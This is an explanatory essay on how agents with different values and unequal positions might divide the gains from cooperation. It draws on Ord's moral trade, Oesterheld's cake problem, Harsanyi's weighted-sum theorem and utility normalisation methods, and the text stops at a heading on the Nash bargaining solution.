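# How agents with different values can share the gains from compromise when their positions are unequal

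## Why is there no obvious fair deal when the parties' positions are unequal?

Agents who want different things can often all do better by following a joint policy, a plan for what each of them will do, than by each pursuing its own ends. The agents can be people, firms, governments or machines, as long as they have preferences and can act on them. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics that goes back to John Nash's papers of the early 1950s, is about how they might divide the gains. An equal split is hard to object to when the parties are in the same position. But if one of them owns more, can do more, speaks for more people or knows more, many divisions look reasonable, and each party does best under a different one.

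Caspar Oesterheld (2017) considers the problem in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* for agents who cannot communicate and so cannot negotiate. He illustrates it with three people who own unequal amounts of cake.

### Where the gains come from

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities in poor countries, thinks that animals do not matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. Neither persuades the other, but they agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Paul loses a small convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he cares about. Victoria had been giving such charities about $100 a year and would not have given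 1 percent for their sake alone, but the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price.

Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. If Paul had shared Victoria's concern for animals, he would probably have given up meat already and would have had nothing to offer her.

Even people with opposite aims can trade in this way. In another of Ord's cases, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to the campaign for it. Both also think well of the charity Oxfam, so they agree to send it the $2,000 instead. The trade can still work when the planned donations are very unequal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, each could still redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he would send his remaining $9,000 to his campaign. The trade can also work when they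 disagree somewhat about the facts. If each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two campaign donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause. Each should then still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

Nothing in the story of Victoria and Paul makes 1 percent the right price, though. Paul might have accepted half a percent, and Victoria might have agreed to 2 percent. As Ord says, which acceptable option the parties reach depends on how they negotiate, and they may lose a good part of the possible benefit in the process.

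### Utilities and feasible deals

A utility function uses numbers to represent how strongly an agent prefers different outcomes, including gambles. Suppose someone assigns 0 to a day at home, 1 to a day at the beach and 3 to a day in the mountains. This person is indifferent between the beach for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of the mountains and a two-thirds chance of staying home, because the gamble also averages 1. The numbers 10, 30 and 70 would represent the same preferences. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so if *u* describes an agent's preferences, *au* + *b* does too for any positive *a* and any *b*. We can therefore compare one person's gains from different changes, but saying that Paul gained twice as much as Victoria has no meaning until somebody fixes a common scale for them.

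An example from Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) illustrates the other basic terms. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend on Alice's aims or on Bob's. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's aims gives her 1 unit of utility. Spending on Bob's aims has diminishing returns. When one party spends *x* units on them, Bob gets √(2*x*) units of utility, and his total is the sum of the utility he gets from Alice's spending and from his own.

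If there is no deal, each party spends everything on its own aims. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. This outcome is called the disagreement point. It is wasteful because Bob's fifth unit adds only 0.33 to his utility, whereas the first unit Alice spent on his aims would add 1.41. If each party instead spends 2 units on Bob's aims and the rest on Alice's, she gets 8 + 3 = 11 and he gets 2 + 2 = 4. The gains from compromise, meaning the increases over the disagreement point, are then 1 for Alice and 0.84 for Bob.

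The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that Alice and Bob can produce through some combination of spending. The pair 11 and 4 is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other feasible pair is better for one party without being worse for the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such pairs. Treutlein tests whether a plan lies on it by comparing the rates at which Alice and Bob can each exchange her utility for his. If the rates differ, both can gain by shifting their spending in opposite directions. In this example, the rates match when both spend the same amount on Bob's aims.

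If that amount is *x*, Alice gets 15 − 2*x* and Bob gets 2√(2*x*), and both do better than at the disagreement point when *x* is between 1.25 and 2.5. At 1.25, Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gains nothing. At 2.5, Bob gets 4.47 and Alice gets 10, the same as at the disagreement point. Every plan in between is Pareto optimal, so ruling out wasteful plans does not narrow the choice.

Gambles can enlarge the set of feasible deals. Ord imagines two friends who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own project. They would achieve much more by working together, but each thinks working together on the other's project is slightly less worthwhile than working alone on their own. Neither joint project is acceptable to both, but a coin flip between them may be, whether the coin is fair or biased. So may a flip where the winner promises to redirect some charitable donations. Each of these options gives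 the friends something new to disagree about, such as how biased the coin should be.

These problems are also simpler when values are additively separable, meaning that the total is a sum of separate contributions from each party's actions. Alice's and Bob's values are of this kind, since Bob's spending does the same amount for Alice whatever she does herself. A utilitarian who wants to maximize total happiness also has additively separable values, but one who cares about average happiness does not, because the effect of adding a moderately happy person depends on how happy everybody else is. Oesterheld gives another example of values that are not additively separable, in which an agent wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere and does not care about a second. Whether to help that agent by working on a proof depends on who else is working on one. When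 values are additively separable, each party can help the others without knowing exactly what everyone else is doing, which is very useful if they cannot talk.

### What symmetry does for similar agents

Parties who cannot sign a contract face a further difficulty because each would like to receive help and give none. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, and any exchange of goods can take the same form. For example, two people may both prefer swapping caps to keeping their own, but each would most like to have both caps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences.

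Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, use a version with two buttons. Each player can either take $1 or give the other player $2. Each cares only about their own money, and neither learns the other's choice until both have chosen. Taking leaves a player $1 better off than giving, whatever the other player does. But each gets $2 if they both give and only $1 if they both take.

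If the other player is a near-copy who differs only in the colour of their shoes, they will follow the same reasoning and almost certainly make the same choice. That makes it very unlikely that one gives while the other takes. The remaining outcomes are that both give or both take, and both players do better if both give. Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, called this superrationality. He compared it to two schoolchildren in different counties who both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. Superrational cooperation means cooperating because one's own choice is evidence that similar reasoners choose the same way.

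Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma with twenty of his friends, using real money. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Universal cooperation would have paid each person $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. Hofstadter had picked people he thought were about equally bright, but that was not enough to make them reason alike, or at least to make them believe they would.

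Many philosophers reject the argument. Causal decision theorists judge an act only by its effects, and pressing a button in one room has no effect in the next. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what the agent should expect on learning that they have done it. Oesterheld finds the case against the causal view much stronger, and he focuses on agents so far apart in a very large universe that no signal could ever pass between them. Superrational cooperation at that distance is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. There is also disagreement about how similar two agents must be for the argument to work. But the question of how to divide the gains arises on either view of rational choice, because even parties who can sign a contract have to agree on its terms.

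When the agents are near-copies of each other, the question of how to divide the gains hardly arises. Both have the same single way to cooperate, and it gives them equal amounts, so a player who knows what to do also knows how the gains will be divided.

Only some differences between the agents make one's conclusion weaker evidence of the other's. Lukas Gloor discusses which ones do in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a post on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Oesterheld's paper. (MSR is short for multiverse-wide superrationality, Oesterheld's name for ECL.) It makes no difference if one agent has a red button and the other a blue one, or if one is playing for apples and the other for money, provided they care equally strongly about the prize. Unequal payoffs can weaken the evidence, because an agent who stands to gain a little from a choice may think about it differently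 from one who stands to gain an enormous amount.

Superrational agents can cooperate even when their actions look nothing alike. Chi and Aldred describe three agents who make decisions in very similar ways. A can keep $1 or give B $4 by clapping her hands. B can keep $1 or give C $5 by whirring her antenna, and C can keep $2 or give A $7 by stamping her wheel. No two of them can repay each other directly. But A can think of her choice as keeping or giving, expect the others to do the same, and clap. If all three give, A, B and C get $7, $4 and $5 instead of $1, $1 and $2.

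The agents in that example gain $6, $3 and $3, so they are already unequal. They avoid a dispute over shares only because each has exactly one way of giving. Lukas Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* describes a case where one agent can choose how much to give. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send her any sum he likes, so "give" no longer specifies a single action for him.

### Three players and six cakes

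In Oesterheld's cake problem, three players in unequal positions own cakes of two flavours and make decisions in strongly correlated ways. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. Their utilities from eating *s* strawberry cakes and *v* vanilla cakes can be written as *s* + 2*v*, 4*s* + *v* and *s* + *v*. Player 1 owns one cake of each flavour, player 2 owns three vanilla cakes, and player 3 owns one strawberry cake, so their starting utilities are 3, 3 and 1.

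The three players know each other's tastes. Each can send the others a box containing any amount of cake, whole or fractional, but they must all send their boxes before any arrive, and they can't communicate. A player who considers only what their own box causes does best by sending nothing. If all three reason this way, player 2 is left with three cakes of the flavour she cares less about, while both strawberry cakes stay with players who value them far less than she does.

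Oesterheld's example of a better division gives player 1 one strawberry cake and two vanilla, player 2 one strawberry, and player 3 two vanilla. Everyone is better off, with utilities of 5, 4 and 2, but the division is not yet Pareto optimal. If player 1 trades his strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, his utility rises from 5 to 6, while player 3 loses nothing because he values both flavours equally. The resulting utilities of 6, 4 and 2 are Pareto optimal.

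It is not the only such division. If the players never cut a cake, exactly three divisions are both Pareto optimal and better for everyone than the start:

| Division | Player 1 has | Player 2 has | Player 3 has | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 3, 3, 1 |
| Oesterheld's example | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla | 5, 4, 2 |
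| Best for player 1 | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 6, 4, 2 |
| Best for player 2 | 2 vanilla | 2 strawberry | 2 vanilla | 4, 8, 2 |
| Best for player 3 | 2 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 4, 4, 3 |

If the players can cut cakes, there are infinitely many deals that waste nothing. For instance, giving player 3 more and more of player 1's vanilla cake gradually changes the payoffs from 6, 4 and 2 to 4, 4 and 3, without any waste. Bargaining theorists have proposed several rules for choosing one deal from such a range, but the players in this game have no obvious reason to expect each other to use any particular rule.

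### What a choice is evidence of, and who deserves what

One of the two difficulties Oesterheld sees is that the players cannot tell what their own decisions correlate with. Suppose player 1 sends player 2 his strawberry cake, which is worth 1 to him and 4 to her. Half a vanilla cake in return would make up his loss. If she sent him all three of her vanilla cakes, she would still have a cake worth 4 to her, which is more than she started with. So she could send anything from half a vanilla cake to three in return.

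Asking what she would do if she reasoned as the other player does doesn't tell player 1 how much cake to send, because his act can be described in several ways. He has sent one cake, which is also half of all the cake he owned and all he had of the flavour he likes less. Her equivalent act is to send one vanilla cake on the first description, one and a half on the second and three on the third. Near-copies don't face this problem, because every sensible description of what one does points to the same act for the other.

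If a player could assign probabilities to the others' actions given each of his own possible actions, he could choose the action with the best expected result. Oesterheld argues that these probabilities are hard to assign when the players' positions differ, even if they know they have identical decision algorithms. Treutlein thinks the problem is more fundamental. To learn what his choice is evidence of, player 1 must work out what a similar reasoner in a different position would conclude, while that reasoner is trying to work out what player 1 will conclude. Player 1 can't settle his beliefs about the others before choosing, because forming those beliefs already involves making choices.

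Wrong guesses can also hurt the players. Even if all three happen to aim for the division that gives them 6, 4 and 2, they can reach it in two ways. In the first, player 1 sends his strawberry cake to player 2 and player 3 keeps his own. In the second, player 1 sends his to player 3, who passes his own on to player 2. In both, player 2 sends away everything she has. If player 1 follows the second plan and player 3 follows the first, player 2 gets no strawberry cake and ends up with nothing. If player 1 follows the first and player 3 the second, she gets both strawberry cakes and player 3 is left at 1, no better off than before.

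The other difficulty would remain even if the players could communicate without limit. As Oesterheld puts it, the asymmetries make it unclear who "deserves" how much. Requiring equal gains doesn't settle this, because the size of each player's gain depends on the arbitrary unit used to measure it. In his example division, the gains are 2, 1 and 1, so player 1 seems to gain the most. But ½*s* + *v* describes player 1's preferences just as well as *s* + 2*v*, and on that scale the gains are 1, 1 and 1. If the same preferences are written as 100*s* + 200*v*, player 1's gain from the same division is 200.

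Counting cakes avoids the problem of units but creates others. Under the division that gives 4, 8 and 2, every player ends up with two cakes. Player 2 brought three of the six and player 3 only one, so player 2 could object that equal portions ignore what each put in. Player 1 could object that player 2 gets all of her favourite flavour while he gets half of his. Player 3 could say that he began with the least and should gain the most. In a symmetric game these standards all lead to the same division, so nobody has to choose between them, but here they lead to different ones.

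Symmetry is a matter of degree, as Oesterheld points out. In one of his games, each of twenty players can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or take $5 for themselves. If all of them are generous, each gets $38. If one player instead received $2.10 from each of the others, for a total of $39.90, it is hard to imagine anyone looking for a different plan because of it. Similarly, suppose one player owns a strawberry cake and values vanilla twice as much, while another owns a vanilla cake and values strawberry twice as much. They should obviously swap. If the second player had an extra tenth of a vanilla cake, they should probably still swap one for one. If she had three whole cakes, there would no longer be an obvious rate. The answer doesn't stop being obvious at any particular point between one cake and three, and two players may lose confidence in it at different points.

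### Ways of being unequal

The cake players differ in what they own and what they like. Parties outside such puzzles differ in more ways, several of which Gloor lists in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*. His list concerns agents with different value systems across a large universe, but most of it applies to any bargain. The differences are roughly of resources, options, numbers and knowledge.

Resources are whatever a party can use for itself or others, such as Player 2's three cakes. The expertise that Gloor lists also counts as a resource, because people who know a cause well, or care about it viscerally, get more done for it with the same effort. The maturity of an agent's civilisation is partly a resource too, though Gloor mentions it mainly because agents at different stages may come to very different conclusions about whether and how to cooperate.

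Differences of options concern what the available actions can do for each party. Gloor calls one of these "benefitability": some values are easier to serve than others. The cake problem contains a mild case. Players 1 and 2 both gain if they swap a strawberry cake for a vanilla one, but no one-for-one swap helps player 3, who likes the flavours equally. He gains only if he gets more cake, which leaves less for someone else.

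The cake problem has one player of each type, so it leaves out differences in how many agents hold each value. Gloor puts the frequency of a value among potential cooperators first on his list. If nine players had the tastes of player 2 and one had those of player 1, the nine might expect the joint policy to favor their tastes, while the one might think that each set of tastes should count equally. Oesterheld also assumes that everyone knows everyone's preferences, which removes differences in knowledge. In practice, strangers can more easily think of a simple, general doctrine such as utilitarianism than of a parochial value that few people hold. Those who hold the parochial value may get little from a joint policy merely because nobody else knows what they want. Some agents also know less about others than others know about them, or are slower to notice that cooperation is possible.

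A few of Gloor's entries fit none of these headings. Some parties have already sunk a lot into their current plans or dislike risk more than others, and holders of minority views may be drawn to whatever the majority considers prestigious. These differences of history and temperament may lead two otherwise similar agents to reason differently about the same offer.

Gloor thinks these difficulties make cooperation without communication "messy" but not impossible. Agents in very different positions can still share a decision problem if they describe it generally enough, by asking which rule would produce the largest gains if everyone followed it. Each agent then carries out that rule by doing what it is well placed to do.

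He also describes how this goes wrong, using two value systems: Straightforwardism, whose practical aims most others share, and Complicatedism, whose aims are unusual and hard to serve. The Straightforwardists notice that they will do very well if everyone thinks crudely about compromise and backs whatever most parties like. They therefore think crudely, and take this as evidence that others do too. But they are tempted to think crudely because it favours them. The Complicatedists have no such reason, so the Straightforwardists' crudeness is no evidence of what the Complicatedists will do.

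## Should all parties maximise the same weighted sum of their values?

In the cake problem, each player has to guess which of many good divisions the others are aiming for. Oesterheld suggests that the players settle on something more general than a division, a single "compromise utility function" that they all maximise with whatever they control. Its general form is fairly easy to work out, but the details, which determine who gets what, are harder.

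### Why the joint criterion is a weighted sum

Oesterheld's main requirement is that if every player likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise function must rank it at least as high. He also assumes that the function, like each player's utility function, values a gamble by averaging over its possible outcomes. Any function that meets these conditions is equivalent to a weighted sum of the players' utility functions, λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ, with no negative weights. John Harsanyi first stated the theorem behind this result in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His proof contained an error, which later authors repaired.

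In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use an example about fruit to explain why a condition about unanimity leads to addition. I add numbers to their example.

Ann and a friend both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana is 1 and a coconut is 0. An apple is worth 0.5 to Ann, and a strawberry is worth 0.75 to her friend. On the joint scale, a banana for each of them scores 1 and a coconut for each scores 0. Suppose a banana for Ann and a coconut for her friend scores 0.6, and the reverse scores 0.4.

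Ann is indifferent between an apple and an even chance of a banana or a coconut. If her friend gets a coconut either way, neither of them minds whether Ann gets the apple or the gamble. The joint value of an apple for Ann and a coconut for her friend must therefore be half of 0.6, or 0.3. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for her friend is worth three quarters of 0.4, which is also 0.3.

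In one coin flip, heads gives Ann and her friend the fruit they each want (the apple and the strawberry), and tails gives them each a coconut. In another, heads gives only Ann the fruit she wants, and tails gives only her friend the one he wants. Each person has the same chances in both flips, so both flips must have the same value on the joint scale. The second flip is worth 0.3, so the first is too, and the apple and strawberry together must be worth 0.6, which is 0.6 times Ann's 0.5 plus 0.4 times her friend's 0.75.

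Someone who cares about equality might still prefer the first flip, because it never leaves one person luckier than the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention philosophers who accept unanimity for final outcomes but reject it for gambles, and others who reject the usual rules for valuing gambles. These objections matter less in a bargain where both parties are indifferent between the two flips.

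Disagreement about probabilities is a bigger problem. If two people are each sure that their own horse will win a race, both prefer betting to not betting, although no single set of probabilities makes the bet good for both. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) note in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that when people disagree in this way, a joint ranking cannot be both coherent and faithful to unanimous preferences. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) requires only a minimal form of unanimity and finds that a rational group must then add its members' values but combine their beliefs geometrically, which involves multiplying probabilities.

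Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so even a player who puts all the weight on their own utility function satisfies it. But the weighted-sum form alone helps players who cannot communicate, because any weighted sum of additively separable values is itself additively separable.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

Treutlein uses an example to show what happens if the parties use different weights. Alice has 10 units to spend and gets 10 on her own. Bob has 5 units. Spending *x* units on Bob's aims gives him √(2*x*), whichever party spends them, so he gets 3.16 on his own.

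Suppose a party maximises Alice's utility plus *r* times Bob's. When it has spent *x* units on Bob's aims, spending another unit on them lowers Alice's utility by 1 and raises Bob's by 1/√(2*x*). The party should therefore keep spending on Bob's aims until √(2*x*) equals *r*. By then it has spent *r*²/2 units and given him *r* units of utility.

If Alice uses a weight of 1 for Bob's utility and Bob uses 3, she spends 0.5 units on his aims and he spends 4.5. She gets 10 and he gets 4. If both use a weight of 2, each spends 2 units on his aims. Bob still gets 4, but Alice now gets 11. With different weights, they waste a unit of the resource here because Bob keeps spending on his own aims long after his returns have fallen, while Alice stops spending on them when the returns on her spending are still high.

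Treutlein proves a general version of this for additively separable values. If all parties maximise the same weighted sum, with every weight positive, the outcome is Pareto optimal. If two parties use weights that are not proportional, and the frontier of what each party can produce is smooth, the outcome is not Pareto optimal. A party maximising a weighted sum stops where the slope of its frontier matches its weights, so these two parties stop at different slopes and still have something to trade.

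The result requires smooth frontiers. If Alice and Bob could each spend only 2 units or nothing on Bob's aims, any weight above 1 would lead to the same choice, so they could disagree about the weights without losing anything. Treutlein expects the result to partly hold for frontiers with kinks, where several sets of weights can select the same point.

Sharing the same weights doesn't make them fair, because choosing the weights amounts to choosing the deal. Both parties gain at any common weight between about 1.58 and 2.24. At 1.92, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's aims, Alice gets 11.31 and Bob gets 3.84. Alice would like both of them to use 1.6, while Bob would prefer 2.2.

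### Weights that favour oneself

Oesterheld argues that a party should not give its own values extra weight, for the same reason that he favours cooperation. If I give extra weight to my values, agents who reason similarly will do the same with theirs.

Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions can each take 10 for themselves or give the other 11. If each counts the other's utility at 90 percent of their own, giving is worth only 9.9 to them, so both take and get 10. With equal weights, both would give and get 11. A smaller bias could allow this trade but still prevent one with a smaller gain, such as giving 10.1 instead of taking 10. Oesterheld adds that agents who compromise with biased weights still have different aims, and so have reason to keep trading until their weights converge.

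He also gives an example in which favouring oneself brings no benefit. A large group of agents are in similar situations, and their choices are perfectly correlated. Each can produce either 10 units of utility for itself or 4 units for each of three randomly chosen members of the group. If they all help others, each can expect 12 units instead of 10, so they should help. This holds whatever the size of the group, and even if each agent is especially concerned with its own values.

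Oesterheld was only moderately confident that biased weights always waste something, and he had no formal proof. Treutlein proved that they do when values are separable and frontiers are smooth, but the theorem doesn't identify the neutral weights. Equal weights are the only plausible choice in Oesterheld's examples because the agents are in the same position, but this symmetry argument doesn't apply to Alice and Bob.

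An agent that weights everyone's values impartially may still spend more effort on some values than on others. If nobody knows much about what a party wants, that party's utility function will rarely change a decision, however much weight it has.

### Putting the parties on one scale

Harsanyi proposed giving everyone equal weight. One argument for this is that people who did not yet know which party they would be might well agree to it. But equal weights are meaningless unless the parties' utilities are measured in a common unit.

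In the units used so far, Alice and Bob maximise the equally weighted sum of their utilities by each spending half a unit on Bob's aims. Alice then gets 14 and Bob gets 2, which is less than he gets alone. If we multiply Bob's utility function by three, they maximise the sum by each spending 4.5 units on his aims. On the original scales, both then get 6, and Alice is much worse off than she would be alone. Oesterheld concludes that dropping the weights only replaces the problem of choosing weights with the problem of choosing units.

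Normalisation means choosing a common scale for different agents' utility functions. Range normalisation puts each agent's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. It happens to work well for Alice and Bob. Over everything they could do together, her utility runs from 0 to 15 and his from 0 to 7.63, so his gets about 1.96 times the weight of hers. She ends up with 11.14 and he with 3.93, and both gain.

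Range normalisation ignores everything between the extremes, however. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord write mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is right, but the problem of finding a common scale is the same. In one case, Sophie has 99 percent confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony and the best is ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation gives a lie on the second theory the same weight as the whole difference between those outcomes on the first, so Sophie should not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

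The three philosophers prefer variance normalisation, which scales utility functions to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). They want theories or people with the same weight to have an "equal say", and give two arguments that variance is the right measure of this.

One argument for giving every party's utility function the same variance is geometric. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the choice, so distance from indifference can serve as a measure of influence. If each option is a dimension and each utility function is a point in the resulting space, the straight-line distance from a function to the nearest indifferent one is proportional to its standard deviation. Equal influence, measured this way, therefore requires equal variance. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules, including range normalisation.

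The other argument comes from the theory of voting power. If one party gets a tiny amount of extra weight, and we know nothing about how the rest of the weight will fall, the extra weight changes the choice between two options only if they were almost tied. The chance that it changes the choice is proportional to the difference in utility the party sees between the options. If the choice does change, the party gains that difference, so its expected benefit is proportional to the difference squared. Giving every party the same average squared difference amounts to giving their utilities the same variance.

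Treutlein summarises the result as giving all players an equal chance of changing the choice. But in the proof, that condition leads to a different rule, which equalises the average absolute difference between options. Variance normalisation follows only if one also counts how much each change is worth.

The scale also depends on which options go into the calculation. If the parties set it afresh for each decision, then in a choice between two options everyone's preferred option gets the same score, so the side with more total weight wins. MacAskill and colleagues show that the parties can then choose B over A, C over B and A over C. They suggest fixing the scale once for all the decisions that might arise, which avoids the cycle but is harder to do in practice.

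*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on this work, describes the search for a principled way to normalise each utility function separately as, in a certain sense, a failure. It adds that any normalisation that leads to Pareto optimal choices is vulnerable to lying, unless one party is a dictator.

### Compromises that leave somebody worse off

A party deciding whether to join a compromise will care less about having an equal say than about doing better than it would alone. Oesterheld's example of a millionaire and a beggar with different aims shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the millionaire has 99 units of money and the beggar has 1, and each unit can go to either person's aims. When either of them spends *x* units on one person's aims, that person gets √*x* units of utility. Without a deal, the millionaire gets 9.95 units of utility and the beggar gets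 1.

Their utility functions have the same range and, if all ways of splitting the money are equally likely, the same variance. Normalising by either range or variance therefore gives them equal weight, and each must spend half of their money on the other's aims. This raises his utility to 7.74 and lowers hers to 7.74. Both would be better off than with no deal if each spent a tenth of their money on his aims and the rest on hers, which would give her 10.39 and him 3.46. Neither normalisation leads to such a deal, because neither depends on who owns the money.

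The beggar may happily accept equal weights, but as with Gloor's Straightforwardists, that is little evidence of what the losing side will do.

Equal resources don't remove the problem. In another of his cases, one agent cares mostly about a state of the world that is rarely attainable, while a second sorts all states into good and bad. Suppose each agent makes 1,000 decisions. In 999 of them, the choice is between giving the first agent a gain worth 0.01 to him and raising the chance of a good state by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 to the second. In the remaining one, the choice is between the first agent's favourite state, which is worth 1 to him, and the same 0.2 gain for the second agent.

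If he acts alone, the first agent gets about 11 from the situations he decides. Under range normalisation, both agents serve him only in the two rare situations, so he gets 2, while the second agent's total rises from 200 to almost 400. Variance normalisation, averaged over the situations, gives him about six times as much relative weight, but an ordinary situation is still worth only 0.06 for him against 0.2 for her, so he again gets 2. He would have done better with a swap in which she gives him her one rare opportunity and he helps her in fifty ordinary situations, which would gain him 0.5 and her 9.8.

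Treutlein's own counterexample to variance normalisation is less convincing. Player 1 can help player 2 by 3 by giving up 1 himself, while player 2's only alternative to her default action would hurt both. If they do nothing for each other, both get 0. Their utility functions have equal variance, so variance normalisation amounts to maximising the plain sum, and player 1 must help. He ends up at −1 and she at 3. But 0 was the best he could get, so no rule could have made both better off. The example therefore doesn't meet the assumption Treutlein makes elsewhere, that everyone can gain from a deal.

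Changing the numbers fixes this. Suppose player 1 can do a favour that lowers his utility by 7 and raises player 2's by 9, while she can do one that lowers hers by 2 and raises his by 6. The variances are again equal. Each favour raises the sum, so under variance normalisation both players do their favours, which leaves him at −1 and her at 7. Range normalisation leads to the same result. But if player 1 flipped a coin and did his favour only on heads, while player 2 still did hers, each would gain 2.5 on average. Both normalisations therefore make player 1 lose even though a compromise was available that would benefit both players on average.

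### Weights that give everyone the same gain

Oesterheld instead proposes choosing the weights so that each party can expect to gain the same amount from the compromise. For Alice and Bob, in their original units, this means a weight of about 2.03. Each then spends 2.05 units on Bob's aims and gains 0.89.

This condition also requires comparing utilities between people, but a badly chosen unit does less damage. If we double Bob's utility function, the weight that equalises the gains is 1.91 on the original scale, where Alice gains 1.33 and Bob 0.67. The change of units moves some of the gain from Bob to Alice, but both are still better off than alone.

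One way to remove the arbitrary unit is to use the same weights for both efficiency and equity. According to *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution*, in 1969 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley treated weights as exchange rates between utilities. He distinguished "efficiency" weights, used to maximise the weighted sum, from "equity" weights, used to make the parties' weighted amounts equal. For Alice and Bob, a weight of 1.92 on Bob's utility serves both purposes. Alice gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68, which multiplied by 1.92 is also 1.31. Rescaling either utility function changes the weight but not the deal, and a standard bargaining rule picks the same deal directly.

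It is also unclear what the gains should be measured against. The simplest comparison is between a world where everyone adopts the compromise and one where nobody does. But a party that cannot make a binding agreement may care more about what its own choice indicates about the other party's. Suppose Alice has 10 units, and doing her part means spending 2 of them on Bob's aims. She thinks that Bob will spend 2 units on his own aims and 3 on hers with 90 percent probability if she does her part, and with 50 percent probability if she doesn't. She can expect 8 + 2.7 = 10.7 if she does her part, and 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 if she keeps everything. The full compromise would give her 11 instead of 10, but by this measure joining it leaves her 0.8 worse off.

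Oesterheld also considers measuring each party's gain against a compromise among all the others that ignores that party. A party whose values many others share would then gain little by joining, because the others would promote those values anyway. That might be a reason to make gains proportional to numbers or resources instead of equal.

### Why the cakes defeat any choice of weights

Even if the parties agreed on a unit and a baseline, suitable weights might not exist. This happens in Oesterheld's cake problem because each player's utility increases linearly with the amount of cake. If the weights are λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, a strawberry cake adds λ₁, 4λ₂ or λ₃ to the weighted sum, depending on who eats it, and a vanilla cake adds 2λ₁, λ₂ or λ₃. Maximising the sum means giving all of each flavour to the player for whom it adds the most. Unless there is an exact tie, at least one of the three players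 gets nothing and is worse off than before, since all three had something to begin with.

With equal weights, player 2 gets both strawberry cakes, player 1 gets all four vanilla cakes, and player 3 gets none. Raising player 3's weight gets him no cake until it reaches twice player 1's weight. Just above that point, he gets all the vanilla cakes and player 1 gets nothing.

If the players can cut cakes, they can still all gain equally. Player 1 gets 2²⁄₇ vanilla cakes, player 2 gets 1¹⁄₇ strawberry cakes, and player 3 gets the rest. Each gains 1⁴⁄₇ in the units used so far, and the division is Pareto optimal. It maximises the weighted sum only if the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 4. But with those weights, every division in which player 1 gets no strawberry and player 2 gets no vanilla has the same maximum sum of 24, including the one that gives all six cakes to player 3. Players who agreed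 on these weights would therefore still have to choose among those divisions.

Treutlein shows that when values are separable, parties who break such ties differently still reach a Pareto optimal outcome, though some of them may end up worse off than without a deal. He thinks exact ties are unlikely in practice, because they require two parties' frontiers to have straight stretches with the same slope. The slopes match in the cake problem because a strawberry cake is worth the same to player 2 whoever sends it. If each extra cake were worth less to the players than the last, a small change in the weights would move only a little cake, and the players could set the division by choosing weights. Since the value of a cake doesn't fall in this way, they have to choose a division directly.

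## Which division do the standard bargaining rules choose?

A bargaining rule takes the feasible set and the disagreement point and picks a single division directly, so it avoids the trouble that weights cause with the cakes. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that such a rule can be read as a prediction of what negotiators will agree on, or as the advice an arbitrator would give about what they should agree on. Economists usually defend a rule by listing a few properties, or axioms, that a sensible rule should have, and proving that only that rule has them all.

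The three best-known rules can all be seen as equalising the parties' gains, but on different scales. The egalitarian solution needs a common scale from outside the bargaining problem. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution measures each party's gain against the largest gain that party could get. The Nash bargaining solution in effect sets the scale by the rates at which the parties can exchange utility at the chosen outcome.

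### Nash's product

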